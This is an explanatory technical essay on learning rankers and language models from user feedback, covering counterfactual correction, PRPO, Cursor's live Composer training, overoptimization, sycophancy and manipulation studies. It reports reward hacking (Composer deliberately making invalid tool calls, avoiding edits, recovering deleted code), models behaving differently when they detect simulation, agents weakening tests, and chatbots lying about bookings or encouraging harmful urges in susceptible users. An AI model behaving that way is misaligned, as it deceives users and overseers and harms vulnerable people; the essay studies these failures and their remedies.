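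If engineers keep training on the same log, however, the ranker stops improving once it shows A 65% of the time, B 32% and C 3%, which are the three completions' shares of the logged accepts. A has the largest share because the old ranker showed it more often. With fresh feedback after each step, the ranker would keep moving toward B.

The correction for an old log multiplies each reward by the new ranker's probability of making that choice, divided by the old ranker's:

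$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}R(a)\right]=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\,R(a)=\sum_a\pi(a)R(a)$$

Here π₀ is the logging policy and π is the new one. Once B's probability has doubled to 49%, each logged accept of B counts twice. This is inverse propensity scoring applied to the ranker's choices instead of the user's attention, and small logging probabilities can again produce large weights and high variance.

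The next table is for a log of 10,000 requests and a new ranker that shows B half the time. If developers accept B 30% of the times it is shown, B should produce 15 accepts per 100 requests. The last column gives the average estimate and its standard error.

| Old ranker showed B on | Weight of each accept | Expected accepts in the log | Estimated accepts per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of requests | 2 | 750 | 15 ± 0.5 |
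| 5% | 10 | 150 | 15 ± 1.2 |
| 1% | 50 | 30 | 15 ± 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 3 | 15 ± 8.7 |

In the last row, one extra accept raises the estimate by five, and about one log in twenty would contain no accepts of B.

The problem is worse for whole rankings because the ratios multiply. If the new ranker is three times as likely to make each of the five choices in a list, that list gets a weight of 243. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) tested this kind of weighting on simulated clicks. On Microsoft's search data, the weighting scored 0.448 in nDCG@5 after a billion interactions, no better than using the raw clicks. Weighting each document by how much attention it got scored 0.481.

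Frequent releases avoid these weights, but they need heavy traffic and expose users to every new version. A little staleness is tolerable. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, about training a coding agent in simulated environments, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says the model's weights often change before a practice session ends. He guesses that this loses a few percent, while waiting for every session to finish would leave half the computing capacity idle.

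### Exploration and its cost

Neither approach can learn about a candidate that the ranker never shows, so the system has to explore by sometimes showing candidates that it predicts will do worse.

With the usual acceptance chances of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 for A, B and C, always showing A would produce 400 accepts per 1,000 requests. Exploring by drawing from the softmax probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% would produce 349, which is 51 fewer.

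Showing A on 95% of requests and picking evenly among the three on the rest loses fewer accepts, about seven per 1,000 requests. Every candidate has at least a one-in-60 chance of appearing, so no weight in a later correction can exceed 60. But B and C each appear only about 17 times per 1,000 requests, so the system learns about them much more slowly.

The number of lost accepts understates the harm from exploration if a bad candidate does more than waste a few seconds. Engineers can limit exploration to candidates with scores close to the best, or to requests where a mistake does little harm, but they then learn little about the candidates and requests they leave out.

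### Staying close to the old ranker when data are thin

A team that trains on logs can also limit how far each new ranker departs from the production ranker. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* calls a new ranker safe if it performs at least as well as the production ranker. This is a modest standard, because a new ranker can meet it and still be poor if the production ranker is poor.

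Gupta and colleagues measure the departure by exposure, the average probability that a user examines a document. Let ρ(d) be document d's exposure under the new ranker and ρ₀(d) its exposure under the old one. The estimated number of clicks per search is

$$\hat U(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_d\frac{\rho(d)}{\rho_0(d)}\,c_i(d)$$

where N is the number of logged searches and c is 1 for a click. Training then maximizes this estimate minus a penalty for risk:

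$$\max_\pi\;\hat U(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot d_2},\qquad d_2=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_d\rho_0'(d)\left(\frac{\rho'(d)}{\rho_0'(d)}\right)^2\right]$$

Z is the total exposure on a page, and ρ′ is ρ divided by Z, so a page's values sum to 1. The divergence d₂ is 1 when the two rankers spread exposure identically, and it grows as their exposure differs more. The variance of a weighted click depends on the square of its exposure ratio, so d₂ contains that square. Gupta and colleagues prove that the variance of the whole estimate is at most Z·d₂/N. Cantelli's inequality, a standard limit on how often an estimate overshoots, then implies that, with probability 1 − δ, true performance is at least the penalized value.

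A worked example shows how the penalty behaves. In the simulations, users examine the result at rank k with probability 1/k² and see only five results. With δ = 0.05, these are the extra penalties, in clicks per search, for making the same swap on every search:

| Searches in the log | Swap results 4 and 5 | Swap results 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.84 |
| 40,000 | 0.0002 | 0.084 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.008 |

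Each simulated document has a 20% to 30% chance of being clicked when examined, so swapping the fifth result with the first can gain at most 0.096 clicks per search. The penalty is far larger than that gain with 400 searches, but slightly smaller with 40,000.

The researchers trained a production ranker on 3% of the labelled queries in each of three public search datasets, then simulated clicks on its rankings. The table gives nDCG@5. "Unpenalized" means the same exposure weights without the risk term.

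| Dataset | Production ranker | Unpenalized, 400 searches | Penalized, 400 searches | Unpenalized, 1 billion | Penalized, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.677 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Microsoft | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.481 | 0.480 |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.706 |

The penalized method starts by copying the production ranker, so it should match it quickly. It needed 89% to 97% fewer interactions to do so, which shortens the period when users get worse results but doesn't show how soon the method improves on the ranker. The results after a billion interactions are more reassuring because they show almost no long-term loss in performance.

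The guarantee is weaker than it looks. Cantelli's inequality covers a ranker chosen before anyone sees the data, but training picks the ranker that looks best on those same clicks, so the stated confidence doesn't strictly apply to the trained ranker. The proof also assumes that clicks follow the position-based model, as they did in these simulations.

### PRPO: limits that don't depend on clicks

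*Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) first extends the penalty to cover trust bias and combines it with a doubly robust estimate, which starts from a model's relevance predictions and uses weighted clicks to correct their errors. But the penalty still weakens as the log grows, so if users don't behave as assumed, more data lets the ranker follow a misleading signal further.

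Their alternative, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), limits the reward for moving each document:

$$\hat U_{\text{PRPO}}(\pi)=\sum_{q,d}f\left(\frac{\omega(d\mid q)}{\omega_0(d\mid q)},\,r(d\mid q)\right),\qquad f(x,r)=\begin{cases}\min(x,\epsilon_+)\,r & r\ge 0\\ \max(x,\epsilon_-)\,r & r<0\end{cases}$$

Here ω is the weight that the ranking measure gives to the document's position, such as 1/log₂(rank + 1) for DCG, and ω₀ is its weight under the old ranker. The value r comes from the click log and is positive for documents that seem worth promoting. PPO clips the probability of a choice, but the probability of a whole ranking is tiny, so PRPO clips each document's position weight instead.

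Suppose ε₊ is 1.15 and a promising document is at rank 6. Moving it to rank 4 would raise its DCG weight by 21%, and moving it to rank 1 would multiply the weight by 2.8, but training counts only a 15% increase in either case. Beyond that limit, the document's gradient is zero. For a document with a negative r, ε₋ similarly removes the reward for pushing it too far down.

These limits don't rely on assumptions about users because they depend only on where the two rankers place documents. If every document kept at least half its old weight, the new ranking would keep at least half the old ranking's DCG, however misleading the clicks were. PRPO still uses a click model to calculate r, and a wrong model can make it promote the wrong documents, but PRPO gives no reward for promoting them past the limit.

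Clipping removes the incentive to move a document past its limit, but the document can still drop past it when others rise above it. The formal guarantee is also weak. *Proximal Ranking Policy Optimization for Practical Safety in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) proves it by setting both limits to 1, which makes the old ranking the best one, so nothing can get worse. This proves that for any tolerance some setting is safe enough, but it doesn't show how much performance engineers could lose at 1.15.

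In simulations where clicks followed the assumed model, PRPO and the penalized doubly robust method both matched the production ranker within about 500 queries. Without protection, the same doubly robust estimate did much worse than the production ranker when it had fewer than 100,000 queries. The researchers then reversed the click probabilities, so that simulated users favored irrelevant documents. With fixed limits, PRPO's largest losses were about 12% on Yahoo's data, 10% on Microsoft's and 20% on Istella's. The penalized method kept getting worse as clicks accumulated.

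With PRPO, engineers have to trade continued improvement against protection from misleading clicks. In the first test, the limits widened as the log grew. ε₋ was 100/N and ε₊ was N/100, where N is the number of logged queries, so the limits already allowed a hundredfold change at 10,000 queries. Widening the limits lets the ranker keep improving but eventually removes the protection, while fixed limits keep the protection but also restrict improvement. One practical compromise would be to keep the limits fixed for each release, test the new ranker on users, and make it the reference for the next round only if it does better.

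### Cursor's live training of Composer

Cursor went furthest with frequent releases. The product became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, but the training described here dates from March and earlier. Cursor's Composer model is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Although it isn't a reranker, the way its training turns user reactions into rewards is still relevant to a live one.

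Jackson and colleagues chose live users because simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Each training cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to users.
2. It collects billions of tokens from their interactions and converts their reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates new weights from those rewards.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering.
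5. If performance hasn't dropped significantly, it releases the checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, compared with about two for the much smaller Tab model. That is short enough to keep the feedback almost entirely on-policy. The signal is still noisy enough to need large batches. Jackson and colleagues expect that using older data would make it easier to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

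An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter delay alone may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. The share of edits that stay can also rise if the agent attempts only easy ones, so it needs checking against how often the agent edits.

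Short cycles also depend on quick feedback. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of proposing an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before the user returns, which would give rarer but clearer feedback on a finished result. By then, Cursor might already have replaced the checkpoint that did the work, so the feedback would apply to an outdated model.

### How the data pipeline becomes part of the reward

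Composer found two ways to avoid bad rewards, and both exploited the way Cursor processed its data.

The first involved tool calls, the commands that an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so failures in those examples carried no penalty. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task.

In REINFORCE, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. If a task has a 20% chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a valid call earns −0.6 on average. A broken call is discarded, so it counts as 0 and is the better choice. The model can learn to make broken calls even when they are left out of training, because each punished attempt lowers the probability of valid calls and so raises the probability of everything else. Cursor fixed this by including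 broken calls as negative examples.

A reranker could learn the same trick if engineers drop every search in which a page failed to load. It could then avoid penalties on queries where it has no good results to offer by putting unreliable pages first. Engineers therefore need to check any exclusion rule as carefully as the reward formula, especially if the ranker's choices affect which records are excluded.

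A penalty can also be too small to have much effect. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the reward for a long session. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to produce the same probabilities without the hint as it does with it.

Composer's second failure was asking questions to avoid risky edits, which raised its reward because part of that reward came from the edits it made. Some questions are useful, so Cursor didn't want to eliminate them. But the reward never made asking more questions a bad choice, and without a change the editing rate would have fallen sharply. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate. Cursor doesn't publish the new formula, so the fix is harder for other teams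 to copy than the monitoring.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every stage from data collection to the reward is a possible target. They argue that cheating is nevertheless harder to sustain than in a simulation, where it simply earns a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempt to cheat helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

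The argument is plausible for failures that users can see. Someone who asks for an edit and gets a fourth question will probably complain. But complaints help training only if they affect the reward, and the discarded tool calls show how a pipeline can lose them. Monitoring caught the excess questions, and it works in simulations too. Cursor reports using it there to catch Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it.

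Jackson and colleagues add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet, because chatbot users sometimes reward manipulation and programmers can reward code that only appears to work. If an agent makes a failing test pass by weakening the test, a developer who checks only the test result keeps the edit and sends no complaint, so both of Cursor's measures of user reaction improve.

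Tests before release can catch some problems that users miss if the model behaves the same way in the tests as it does with users. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in the Sequoia Capital interview that during training, the model can sometimes detect that its environment is simulated, and it then behaves differently than in production.

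## How optimising for approval departs from serving users

Acceptance is only a proxy for serving users. A developer might keep an edit that merely weakens a failing test, even though it doesn't help them. A reranker trained on acceptance can mispredict what users will accept, or correctly predict that they will accept something that turns out badly for them. More feedback improves the predictions, but if users like flattery, it also makes the reranker better at choosing flattery.

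### Selection error

Picking the highest score causes trouble even if the scoring function is right on average. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value to the user plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the score has a variance of 2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. The value behind a given score is, on average,

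$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value}\mid\text{score}]=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\times\text{score}=\frac{\text{score}}{2}$$

where σ_v² and σ_e² are the variances of value and error. The winner's value therefore averages 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error. Errors average zero across all candidates, but picking the top score favors candidates whose errors happen to be positive. This probably contributed to the AliExpress reward model's overestimates for the ranker trained against it.

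Ranking by this score is still worthwhile. A candidate picked at random has an average value of 0, and a perfect scorer's pick would average 1.77. If the errors are normally distributed, adding candidates keeps raising the average value of the one chosen.

### Rare, large errors

A heavy-tailed error is usually small but occasionally enormous. When errors are normally distributed, extremely lucky ones are so improbable that a very high score usually means a good candidate with a moderately lucky error. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is usually the result of one huge error, so it is little evidence of the candidate's quality.

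As a simplified example of the effect, suppose a scorer rates 99% of candidates perfectly but hugely overrates the other 1%, whatever their quality. The probability that a list of n candidates contains none of the overrated ones is 0.99ⁿ. The table compares the average value of this scorer's top candidate with the average in the normal-error case.

| Candidates | Normal errors | One candidate in 100 hugely overrated |
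|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.22 |

The scorer with rare errors is better on short lists and much worse on long ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why with a formula for the average value of the best of N candidates:

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Here u is a candidate's score as a quantile, so 0.99 means it outscores 99% of the generator's outputs, and Q(u) is the average true value of candidates at that quantile. As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) shifts toward the highest scores. At N = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A test of average accuracy can easily miss a fault confined to that 1%.

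Gui and colleagues assume that true value has an upper limit and that errors don't depend on true value. They prove that as N grows, the winner's average true value approaches the maximum if errors are normal, but levels off below it if errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails. With still heavier tails, the average eventually falls back to that of a random candidate. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly finds that the outcome depends on whether the error or the true goal has the heavier tail.

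Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can do worse than choosing one at random if the scorer tends to overrate bad candidates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A spurious feature changes their scores to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the scorer ranks the worst output first whenever it appears. The generator produces that output only 2% of the time. A single random output has an average acceptability of 0.74. The highest-scoring of four outputs averages 0.84, but with 16 outputs the average falls to 0.76, and with 64 it falls to 0.54.

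### Overoptimized reward models

Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while true quality stops improving or falls. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces a well-known experiment that measured this for best-of-n and PPO. The score from the reward model used for selection or training diverged from the score of a separate reference model.

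Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public tasks. Each prompt came with 32 answers that a program or an answer key could check. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers with scores in the top eighth were better than average. The six exceptions all came from one set of Python problems. With one reward model, the share of correct programs was highest when the top-scored program was taken from two candidates, and 5.9 percentage points lower when it was taken from 32. With three others, the top-scored of 32 programs was correct less often than a random one, by 8 to 17 percentage points.

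These models scored general quality rather than user acceptance, and the researchers didn't establish why code was harder. The result is still a concern for code editors, because a developer who only glances at a suggestion may also overrate plausible but wrong programs.

A KL penalty doesn't always prevent overoptimization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty works if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true value, but can fail if they are heavy-tailed. Suppose a generator produces an output with an undeserved reward of 1,000 once in a million attempts. Making that output a thousand times as common adds about 1 to the average reward but only 0.006 to the KL divergence. The policy still behaves normally 99.9% of the time, so users get almost no benefit from the higher reward.

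Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also point out that this failure can't occur when the reward has an upper limit. A predicted chance of acceptance can't exceed 1, so a policy trained on it is protected. Best-of-n isn't protected, because it uses only the order of the scores, and compressing them into the range from 0 to 1 leaves the same candidate on top.

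### Meta's Love reactions

Even if approval could be predicted perfectly, it might not be worth pursuing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Meta's chatbot to earn Love reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply.

Users give Love reactions to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers chose them partly because they predicted which new users would still be active in the second week. New users whose first-day share of Love reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a product may give more Love reactions.

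The team then trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million replies, 10% of which had received a Love reaction. Its AUC on later conversations was 0.85. The team also used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured in live tests.

Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions directly on Love reactions. The correlation therefore supports using P[Love] to compare models like these, but doesn't show that P[Love] stays accurate once a model is trained to maximise it.

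For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The model drafted four replies to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write the one that scored highest. A KL penalty limited how much training changed the model. All three versions had rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), based on annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight on P[Love].

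| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in average P[Love] score | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million live prompts, and the aggressive one earned about 1,280 Love reactions per million replies instead of 1,000. The scores rose more than the live reactions did, as we would expect from selection error. But the 95% intervals for the live changes run from 0.7% to 18.7% and from 18.7% to 37.4%, so the predictions may have been accurate. The intervals also treat every prompt as independent, though one person may send many.

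Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the helpfulness score has an arbitrary zero point. The helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's reply about 52% of the time.

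Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version but no further in the aggressive one. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, so P[Love] sometimes penalized refusals that were correct. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead.

The most visible failure was that the trained models said goodbye too often. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one, so the models learned to write endings like "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

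These farewells probably explain little of the 28% gain. If a reply with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, adding it to another 2.1% of replies raises the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain seems to come from a more cheerful tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Reply length hardly changed.

It's harder to tell whether the new tone served users. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at separating factual from non-factual replies, and they don't report whether the trained versions kept more users. Warmth can also reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief.

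### GPT-4o and thumbs-up data

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

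The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI explains that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but that it can also favor agreeable answers. In the company's early assessment, this reward and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

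Neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs data, and each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the episode doesn't prove that thumbs data alone would have caused the problem. But it shows that a new approval reward can do harm by diluting other rewards, even if its weight looks small.

OpenAI's sycophantic model update shows how user approval can mislead the people deciding whether to release a model. The offline tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. A test that measures whether people like a model will tend to favor one that flatters them.

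### How much comes from preference training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that selection by itself can increase flattery. Let g be 1 if a reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the reply's score as a quantile. Choosing the best of N replies changes the share that agree by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

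Reranking raises the share of replies that agree with the user if agreeing replies are overrepresented among the highest scores, and lowers it if they are underrepresented. Suppose half of a chatbot's drafts agree with the user, and the reranker picks the highest-scoring of four. The chosen draft agrees 94% of the time if every agreeing draft outscores every correcting one, and 6% of the time if every correcting draft outscores every agreeing one.

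To see which case is common, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

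In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question how much of the problem starts with preferences. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Models that had learned from example answers, but had no preference training yet, already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

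The two results are compatible. If a reward model gives agreement higher scores on a minority of questions, training against it can increase sycophancy on those and reduce it on others, with little change overall. Yang's team also studied preference data curated by developers, not live feedback from users. Shapira and colleagues suspect that live feedback is worse, because the person judging the answer is the one who holds the mistaken belief, but they did not test this.

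### Simulated users who reward manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user feedback can produce worse behavior than flattery. The researchers used KTO to repeatedly train a chatbot, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on positive and negative reactions from users played by language models.

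In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and reacted badly when the chatbot told them, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Because the chatbot had already been through safety training, it almost never did so at first, but it learned to within a few rounds.

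The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting respond well to encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

An invented example shows why training can lead a chatbot to treat such a small group differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 40% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 10% and 60%. A chatbot that can't tell users apart does best by always being honest, which gets approval 59.6% of the time. One that can tell them apart gets 60.6% by encouraging only the susceptible users, and the company would see this as a one-point improvement.

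The team tried two remedies:

- **Added safety training.** They mixed in standard data on harmless behavior, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behavior, but it did improve the chatbot's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering.** Another language model checked each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

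The public tests often detected no change in the manipulative chatbots, even when they had received no added safety training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests found no difference from the original model.

These results are limited evidence about real people because the user reactions were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call some of them unrealistic. But their argument holds as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies and the model has enough information to recognize those users. Both conditions are plausible for a chatbot that remembers its users.

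### Feedback in hindsight

Some failures occur because users judge an answer before they know how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for their judgement. They tested the idea on chatbots that advise shoppers.

Each shopper has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and asks about three products whose features only the chatbot can see. With ordinary feedback, the chatbot can earn a good rating by falsely claiming that a product meets the requirement. With hindsight feedback, a language model simulates the purchase and its result before the evaluator rates the advice. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so making the product sound better doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

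Another language model supplied the training feedback, but 200 people then tried the finished chatbots. They rated the advice after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the advice again.

| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
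| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers could return the item) | 64% | 23% |

Utility is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot whose customers were better off.

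The task suits the method because a single fact determines whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences can be more complicated and take longer to appear. Returns and refunds give real shops a natural form of hindsight feedback, though customers may keep a bad product because returning it is a nuisance.

### What a reranker can and can't do

A reranker can choose a reply that invents a booking or says "Bye! Sending Love!" only if the generator writes it, which limits the harm. If a generator writes a manipulative reply with probability p, then n drafts include one with probability at most np. With n = 4, a reply that appears once in 10,000 drafts can therefore be chosen at most four times in 10,000, however highly the reranker scores it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a related reason why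 best-of-n is relatively safe: for large n, its divergence from the generator grows only with the logarithm of n.

The limit protects little when the unwanted behavior is common. If 20% of drafts flatter the user and the scorer always ranks flattering drafts above the rest, the top-ranked draft will be flattering 59% of the time with four drafts and 97% of the time with 16. A code reranker can similarly keep choosing programs that only look correct, or short suggestions, which acceptance scores seem to favor.

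The limit also disappears if the generator learns from the ranker's choices. Suppose the reply that appears once in 10,000 drafts always scores highest, and the generator learns to reproduce the winning replies exactly. With four drafts per round, the reply's share grows to 0.6% after three rounds, 10% after five and 81% after seven. Real training is less exact and usually includes a KL penalty, but Meta's models did learn from the best of four drafts in this way. People who supply the candidates can cause similar feedback, for example when sellers rewrite product descriptions to suit a shop's ranking.

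A reranker can also influence people when every candidate is honest. In the coffee example, every item was genuine, but the order changed what people bought. Rewarding purchases reinforces an order whether it helps customers find what they want or makes them overspend.

A reranker that uses a person's history could also learn to target users, showing flattering replies or impulse purchases only to the people who respond to them. Williams and colleagues cite earlier evidence that recommender systems, which also select content rather than write it, can have incentives to influence users in harmful ways. Removing personal features from the ranker would make targeting harder, but it would also leave the ranker with less information about what each person needs.

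### Which remedy fits which failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or fewer candidates | The ranker favors candidates whose scores are unreliable | Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works for light-tailed, independent errors but can fail for heavy-tailed ones |
| Separate rewards for quality and safety | Approval crowds out usefulness | Meta's live test: a smaller P[Love] weight cost less helpfulness, but "bye" still became more common |
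| Penalty for agreement | Evaluators reward agreement with false beliefs | Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest sufficient penalty, but didn't test it |
| Hindsight feedback | Users approve before they know the outcome | Liang and colleagues' study with 200 people |
| Filtering the training data | Users reward harmful replies | Williams and colleagues' simulations, with mixed results |
| Audit of top-scoring candidates | The score fails where selection relies on it most | Gui and colleagues' tests on 65 combinations of model and task |

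KL limits don't correct a mistaken target. If users reward flattery, the ranker still moves toward it, but not as far. Similar limits can do little even against prediction errors, as with the discriminator in EG-Rerank+. Another remedy for prediction errors is to train several reward models and trust a candidate less when their scores for it differ, but models trained on feedback from the same flattered users will all score flattery highly.

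Adding separate quality rewards changes the training target, but a large gain in approval can still outweigh a loss of quality in the total. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, in which P[Love] counts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. They expect this rule to allow a "bye" when the user is really leaving but not after every message. A reranker can apply such a rule without any training by removing low-quality candidates before it sorts the rest by predicted acceptance. The quality score needs a source other than user approval, such as tests that run the code.

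The agreement penalty is also simple to apply to a fixed list, because the system just subtracts a set amount from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. It is harder to detect agreement, which can be implicit, and to know that the belief is false. A ranker trained against an imperfect detector may learn to favor flattery that the detector misses.

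Delayed feedback is best suited to suggestions that look good at first and fail later, such as code that crashes on an empty list. It doesn't help if the user never discovers the problem. For example, a therapy client whom a chatbot has encouraged to drink may still approve of the advice a week later.

Audits can catch failures that nobody anticipated when designing the reward, as Cursor's monitoring did when Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits. In Gui and colleagues' audit, engineers use a sample of reliably labelled candidates to check whether the highest-scoring ones are better than average. If they aren't, the engineers limit how many candidates the ranker can choose from. For the six combinations that failed this check, the limit raised the share of correct answers on held-out prompts by 9.2 percentage points compared with choosing the highest-scoring of 32 candidates.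 An ordinary test of ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well, so a team that already runs one may not need a new statistic.

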